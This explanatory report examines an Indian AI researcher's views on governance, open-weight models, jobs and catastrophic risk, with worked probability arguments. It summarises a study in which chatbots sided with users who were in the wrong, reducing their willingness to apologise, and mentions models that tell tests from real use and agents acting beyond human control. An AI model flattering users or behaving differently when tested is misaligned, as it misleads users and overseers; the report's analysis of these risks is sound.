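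Ravindran thinks getting them to measure usage was a major step, because without measurements nobody can tell which problems deserve attention. A government cannot predict how jobs will change without knowing which industries are adopting AI and how quickly. He also considers job displacement a safety issue. He worries that if people leave a role and AI does most of the work, the system will be acting alone before it is ready, and he is unsure that it will be ready in his lifetime.

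Usage data would partly help with that problem. They could show that many Indian accountants use a chatbot to check invoices, but a government would need employment figures to learn whether firms had stopped hiring accountants. Usage data are also a poor guide to what a model could do if misused, since a dangerous capability may rarely appear in ordinary use. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies had made commitments on dangerous capabilities, including a promise to set thresholds for severe risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told Nolan it was a good sign that the Delhi summit had produced any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

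Ravindran acknowledged that the group kept the commitments "lightweight" in what companies had to guarantee. He said two companies still declined to sign, which sidetracked the process. He did not name the companies, and neither Nolan nor Perrigo mentions a refusal.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly appointed Ravindran to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 12 February 2026, days before the summit. According to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve for three years in a personal capacity. On the Expert Advisory Panel, by contrast, he was India's nominee.

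The advisory panel comments on the International AI Safety Report, which focuses on frontier AI, while the UN panel produces its own annual assessment of existing research and covers AI's opportunities and effects on society as well as its risks. That wider scope suits Ravindran, who said in June that he preferred the previous edition of the safety report and disagreed with many things in the current one, though he did not say which. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

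Fudan University explains that the UN panel supplies evidence, while governments debate policy at a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel published a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first dialogue in Geneva. Its members warned that AI's benefits will not reach people fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and governance, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. They also warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, as IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, reported.

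Ravindran shares responsibility for this report with 39 others, so it is weak evidence of his own views. The panel also plans thematic briefs, and its next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

### Frontier models in two countries

When Singh said that a small number of countries control the most capable models, Ravindran corrected this to "two countries", meaning the United States and China. Asked what a fairer arrangement would look like, he said he had no good answer, but suggested that India should try to join the two, if at all possible, as well as negotiate for access. He said India could use its large market as leverage, as it has in other industries. Because governments will probably decide who may use the most dangerous models, he thought India should negotiate with other states as well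 as with companies.

Joining them would be expensive. The United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. India announced a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, up from the 38,000 it was offering in August 2025. An essay included by Singh and colleagues recommends a cheaper strategy than a "sovereignty moonshot": India could become important at a few bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors, and use that position to bargain.

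India's market is an asset, and Anthropic said at the summit that India had become its second-largest market. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that other countries have little leverage, because frontier development happens almost entirely in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Ravindran's argument also suggests that India's market would help less if Washington restricted a model on security grounds. A company that wants Indian customers has a reason to offer India good terms on products it already sells, but it may be unable to offer a restricted model on any terms. India would then need something that the American government wants.

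Ravindran said that diplomacy is harder to get right than safety research, and that the next dollar should go to governance before alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) or interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs). Singh also asked him whether he expected a binding international safety treaty in his lifetime, but the published transcript omits Ravindran's answer.

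### Open models

Open-weight models offer another way to reduce dependence. At the summit, Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, argued that every organisation using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button", so that a foreign supplier cannot cut it off. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights has that control. Ravindran called open-source models a "net positive" for safety in a quick-fire round that allowed no explanations. His research suggests one reason, since his group could test and retrain open models in ways a closed model would not have allowed.

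The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. If a company discovers that people are misusing a model on its own servers, it can block them, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to copies on other people's computers, and users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which appears to be the edition Ravindran recommends to everyone, makes this point about recall.

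He recognises at least part of the problem. Earlier in the podcast he found it "even more concerning" that some open-weight models seemed to have cyberattack capabilities similar to a restricted model's, and he said open models would make the side effects of frontier AI hard to contain. He may still believe the benefits outweigh the risks overall, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

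But a net benefit across all open models does not show that the next release is safe. A small model that explains crop diseases can do little harm even if nobody can withdraw it. Releasing a single model that could help someone build a biological weapon could outweigh the benefits of many harmless releases. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later, but cannot take them back once they are out. This is a reason to test the most capable models before releasing their weights, and it leaves most of Ravindran's case for smaller open models intact.

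### Frugal AI

In November 2026, CeRAI proposed "frugal AI", under which public bodies would use the smallest model that meets their needs. This would make access to the largest models less important for many public services. IIT Madras's director, V. Kamakoti, released the proposal at a conclave on AI governance. According to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026), the researchers also want these smaller systems to be specialised and multilingual. In *AI models for India*, Ravindran makes a related case to Indian businesses, that they have an opportunity to build models for particular fields and for Indian languages.

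This proposal and his advice that India should try to join the two leading countries can fit different tasks, though they seem at odds. A chatbot for pregnant women in Santali might work well on a small model, if it passed a test like the one above. Finding the flaws in a bank's software before an attacker does may require the strongest model available, and Ravindran said in June that India still has to rely on someone else's model for that.

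## What Ravindran has said about catastrophic risk, December 2025 to September 2026

Ravindran prefers small, specialised models and has doubts about where the largest ones are heading. He explained these doubts and discussed catastrophic risk in interviews in December 2025, June 2026 and September 2026. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale through misuse, failure or loss of human control. It includes existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

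### December 2025: superintelligence and the nuclear button

Warrier (2025) interviewed Ravindran for the Indian news site Rediff in *'TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen'*. Ravindran doubted that current methods were the best route to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks) and was not sure they would get there at all. He was not completely convinced that AI would match human intelligence "uniformly" even decades from now. He wanted a variety of models with different strengths, much as one person is good at mathematics and another at politics.

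He also doubted that superintelligence was the best way to get value from AI. For a system to help every student in India, he said, 95 per cent of the necessary AI capability already exists, and the remaining work is engineering and connectivity. This is a good argument about where India should spend its money, but it does not settle how dangerous frontier AI is, because frontier AI could be a poor investment and still be dangerous.

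Warrier asked him about a warning from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, that by 2030 people must decide whether to risk losing control of AI. Ravindran replied that AI already beats people at chess and many other tasks, though very unevenly. He said control is a different matter, and that people still have it and can decide whether to give it away. He added that nobody would let an automated system decide whether to press the nuclear button, and that people should never "give up our agency where the risk is high".

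So he accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe if people gave it enough power. But the nuclear button is an easy case, because it involves a single decision with obvious stakes. Organisations usually hand over power in smaller steps. A bank might let software flag suspicious payments, then block them, then freeze accounts, and each step would look safe because the previous one had worked.

### The forecast a year later

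In the same interview, Ravindran predicted that the hype about frontier models would slow down because companies would not deliver "to the extent of the hype". He did not expect funding to collapse, since AI search and coding tools were already useful.

The forecast soon looked too cautious about raw capability. Singh pointed out in their podcast that by June 2026 models could find software flaws on their own and combine several into an attack. Ravindran replied that people had not expected this.

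That does not show whether the forecast was right, because he was referring to hype about superintelligence. A model can be very good at attacking software and much worse at other things, which is the unevenness he described.

Unevenness is only partly reassuring, though. Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that an AI system could be dangerous without beating people at everything, if it is good enough at something like hacking or manipulation. The writer Rutger Bregman, who for years believed the sceptics, now thinks that the people who warned of danger have the better forecasting record (*Yes, you should panic about AI*, 2026). That record is a reason to take them seriously, but it is a record of predicting capabilities and does not show that they are right about catastrophe.

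### June 2026: one in a million

In his podcast with Singh, Ravindran explained why the Delhi summit had not led with existential risk. He said it would be wrong to open by telling people "there is a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI". The podcast's published transcript is machine-made and may contain errors.

That is one in a million. He gave no period, method or evidence for the number, and he was imitating a bad way to start a conversation, so it is rhetoric rather than an estimate, though it suggests he thinks the risk is tiny. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify some work on prevention.

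He also named "existential risk" and "explainability" as the most overused terms in AI safety. The year before, his own group had published a measure of how far to trust a model's explanations, so he presumably doesn't think a subject is worthless because its name is overused. His unspecified disagreements with the 2026 International AI Safety Report may also concern existential risk.

Earlier in the podcast, Singh asked him about models' new ability to find and exploit software flaws. Ravindran compared this to a "black swan", an event that people fail to anticipate however much they plan. He expected a new equilibrium in which automated vulnerability checks become a normal part of testing all new code. He did not think this was the end of secure software, but he said there would be disruption and that India had to keep it from becoming too catastrophic.

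The equilibrium is plausible for software that somebody maintains. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a program that 1,000 hospitals use. The supplier fixes it within a week, and 900 hospitals install the fix within a month. The other 100 are now in more danger than before, because attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw was. How bad the transition gets depends on the hospitals that haven't installed the fix, and many countries will have more of them than in this example.

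The black swan comparison also fits poorly with a one-in-a-million risk. If most specialists did not expect this capability a year earlier, they should be cautious about dismissing other capabilities with near certainty.

### Jobs

Ravindran worries both that AI will act alone too soon and that there will be fewer software jobs for graduates. In December he said software companies would no longer absorb 400,000 to 500,000 computer science graduates, and that the remaining jobs, in structuring programs and leading projects, might employ a few hundred thousand people. He expected more small firms to offer niche coding services, since AI lowers the cost of starting one.

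He compared this to TikTok, which gave perhaps a couple of million people a livelihood that nobody had foreseen. The comparison shows that new kinds of work can appear, but not that there will be enough jobs or that they will go to the people who lost theirs. Ravindran partly concedes this. He worries most about people in their forties, who would have to retrain and are not senior enough to be indispensable.

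### Emotional dependence and the apology study

When Singh asked which risk gets too little attention, Ravindran named emotional dependence on AI and AI-related psychosis. He had already told Warrier that people's emotional connection to AI was "very scary", because they read empathy into an algorithm that produces words.

As evidence, he described a recent study without naming it. In his account, people who are rude to someone on social media and then discuss it with an AI model become less likely to apologise because the model takes their side. The closest match is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Sycophancy here means agreeing excessively with users or flattering them.

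The researchers first measured how common it is in 11 leading models. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by people the community had judged to be in the wrong. In 51 per cent of cases, on average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault. The Decoder describes one exchange in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

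Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments:

- **Written scenarios.** They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the human consensus against it. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves 62 per cent more in the right, and were 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.
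- **Live chats.** They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make repairs.

In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher and trusted the model more. This gives companies a reason to keep it sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title, reporting three experiments with 2,405 people and the same effect on willingness to repair.

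This is good evidence that flattery from a chatbot can change what people intend to do. It is weaker evidence for Ravindran's version, because the experiments compared one kind of AI response with another. They do not show that someone who consults an AI apologises less than someone who consults nobody, or a loyal friend. The researchers also measured intentions after one session, whereas emotional dependence would develop over months. The human answers mostly reflect American norms, so an Indian study might find a different gap.

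Ravindran thinks there are enough researchers to study such effects without waiting for others to deal with existential risk. Bengio agrees that nobody has to choose between the two. He compares choosing to ignoring future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts.

### September 2026: no "clean path"

A former Anthropic researcher warned that the company was racing to build technology that "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed.

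Ravindran responded in a two-part interview. In the first part, *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* (Warrier, 2026), he said that there is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination" and that people would have to make "a long set of decisions" before anything happened in the real world. He also said that governments can set legal guardrails and rules on liability, but companies have to build the technology that enforces them.

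In the second part, *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* (Warrier, 2026) reports that Ravindran's biggest fear is people rushing to deploy AI before it is ready. He also asked what economic value superintelligence would have, and said that pursuing it without an answer would cause "all kinds of challenges".

Ravindran wants the UN panel to tell policymakers what the scientific evidence shows about AI, and to avoid both fear-mongering and hypotheses. That would be hard, because any claim about a catastrophe that has not happened is partly a hypothesis, and so is his concern about what chatbots will do to children. Bengio distinguishes between unlikely scenarios and uncertain ones, and thinks that if a scenario is plausible but its details are unclear, researchers should work out the details before dismissing it.

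### The argument from human decisions

Ravindran's remarks about the nuclear button and the long set of decisions fit together as an argument:

1. AI can cause a catastrophe only if a series of decisions gives it the means.
2. People make those decisions.
3. People can refuse at each step, and will usually do so when the stakes are high.
4. A catastrophe therefore requires many failures in a row, which is very unlikely.

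Suppose a catastrophe requires people to make ten bad decisions, and each decision has a 25% chance of being bad. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten are bad is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

The result depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a race between companies or countries, and that during a race people make the wrong choice 90 per cent of the time. The chance of ten failures is then at least 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 per cent, which is more than 30,000 times the figure that assumes independence. There are also many companies and governments, and only one of them has to make all ten mistakes for a catastrophe to happen.

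There is some evidence of such a race. In an interview at the Delhi summit carried by Japan Today, Stuart Russell said that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but cannot do it alone, because their investors would fire them. He says some of them told him this privately. Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, quotes the same argument about countries, that China may go ahead if the United States stops. Ravindran's own biggest fear, that people will rush AI into use before it is ready, also suggests that they cannot be relied on to refuse. His remark about the nuclear button was advice about what people should do, and is less useful as a prediction of what they will do.

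Deliberate misuse is a different problem, because a person who wants to cause harm has no reason to refuse. Other people may still refuse to help, such as a laboratory supplier who turns down a suspicious order, but only if they know what they are taking part in. Bengio notes that organised criminals would probably carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that an AI was paying them.

Loss of control is harder to reconcile with the idea that people make each decision, because a person may decide only to let an agent act, and the agent may then make many more decisions itself. The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report judged that the systems of the time were not capable of this, which supports Ravindran, but that they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous work. It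 also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so a company could approve a release without knowing what the model can do. Down To Earth's *The AI Slowdown debate is back* reported that by September, AI companies were finding it hard to predict what their systems would do with enough autonomy.

The long series of decisions is still useful, because every step that needs human approval is a chance to notice a problem, and liability rules can give people a reason to say no. The argument is a good case for adding and protecting such steps, but a weaker one for believing that the existing steps are enough.

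### Bengio's formula

Bengio proposes a formula that helps to show how much work the argument has to do. It uses four probabilities, all of which assume no relevant change in regulation:

- **A:** within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, someone deliberately tells such a system to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if so, someone gives it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, so that it pursues harmful goals of its own.
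- **D:** if A happens and then B or C, existing defences still prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D). The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens.

The numbers below are illustrative, and neither Bengio nor Ravindran proposed them. With A at 50 per cent, B at 20, C at 30 and D at 90, the risk is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.1, or 2.2 per cent.

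| Assumption | A | B | C | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 30% | 90% | 2.2% |
| Nobody gives AI dangerous autonomy | 50% | 20% | 0% | 90% | 1% |
| Superhuman AI is ten times less likely | 5% | 20% | 30% | 90% | 0.22% |
| Both of these changes | 5% | 20% | 0% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Near-perfect defences only | 50% | 20% | 30% | 99.99955% | 0.0001% |

Ravindran's doubts about superintelligence lower A, and his advice never to give up control lowers C. With both lowered as in the table, the risk is still one in a thousand, mainly because deliberate misuse remains. His claim about the long set of decisions bears mostly on D, since it concerns what would stop a dangerous system from doing damage. To reach one in a million through D alone, defences that fail one time in ten would have to fail about 22,000 times less often. If A and C had already fallen as in the table,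 a failure rate of one in 10,000 would be enough.

It is hard to be sure that human institutions are that reliable. Bengio recommends averaging the result over the values that experts consider possible. Suppose Ravindran were 99 per cent confident that the defences are practically perfect, and allowed a 1 per cent chance that they fail one time in ten. With the starting values for A, B and C, the average risk would be about 220 in a million, nearly all of it from that 1 per cent chance.

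### Is the fear a Western moat?

Ravindran told Warrier that presenting AI as having only scary outcomes is fear-mongering. He said the West does it to scare others away from using AI and so protect a "moat", a lasting advantage over competitors.

Others share the suspicion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discusses a *New York Times* essay in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that AI companies profit from panics. She describes an episode in which Amodei called for more regulation of frontier AI while a rumour was spreading that AI had broken a widely used form of encryption, and Anthropic's share price jumped. Parekh gives both sides and leans against Tufekci's view.

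The moat is more believable as a barrier to rival developers than to users. Perhaps only the largest companies could afford to comply with strict rules. But those companies want Indian customers, so they would lose money by frightening Indians away from AI.

The claim also fits poorly with warnings from people who have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 and says that people are not taking the dangers seriously enough. The Indian computer scientist Srinivasan Ramani uses Microsoft's Copilot every day, yet in *AI is the surest way to a global catastrophe* (2026) he calls AI the surest route to global catastrophe that humanity has invented. Joe Benton, a former safety manager at Anthropic, called for more transparency and independent safeguards, according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises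 alarm over AI race to superintelligence and risks to humanity* (2026). Benton is a weaker example because former employees of AI companies may still own shares.

Prathosh AP of the Indian Institute of Science has called AI "a civilisational crisis" (Aravind (2026), in *‘A civilisational crisis’*). The concern is what remains for people when AI can do their work, which is closer to Ravindran's worry about jobs than to Hinton's warnings. Western opinion is also divided. Jerry Kaplan, an American AI veteran, thinks the predictions of doom are wrong (Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*).

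Ravindran may still be right about some companies' motives, but a company can profit from a warning that is true, just as a firm that sells locks can be right about burglars. In the Indian commentary *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the companies' warnings may be self-serving but argue that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.
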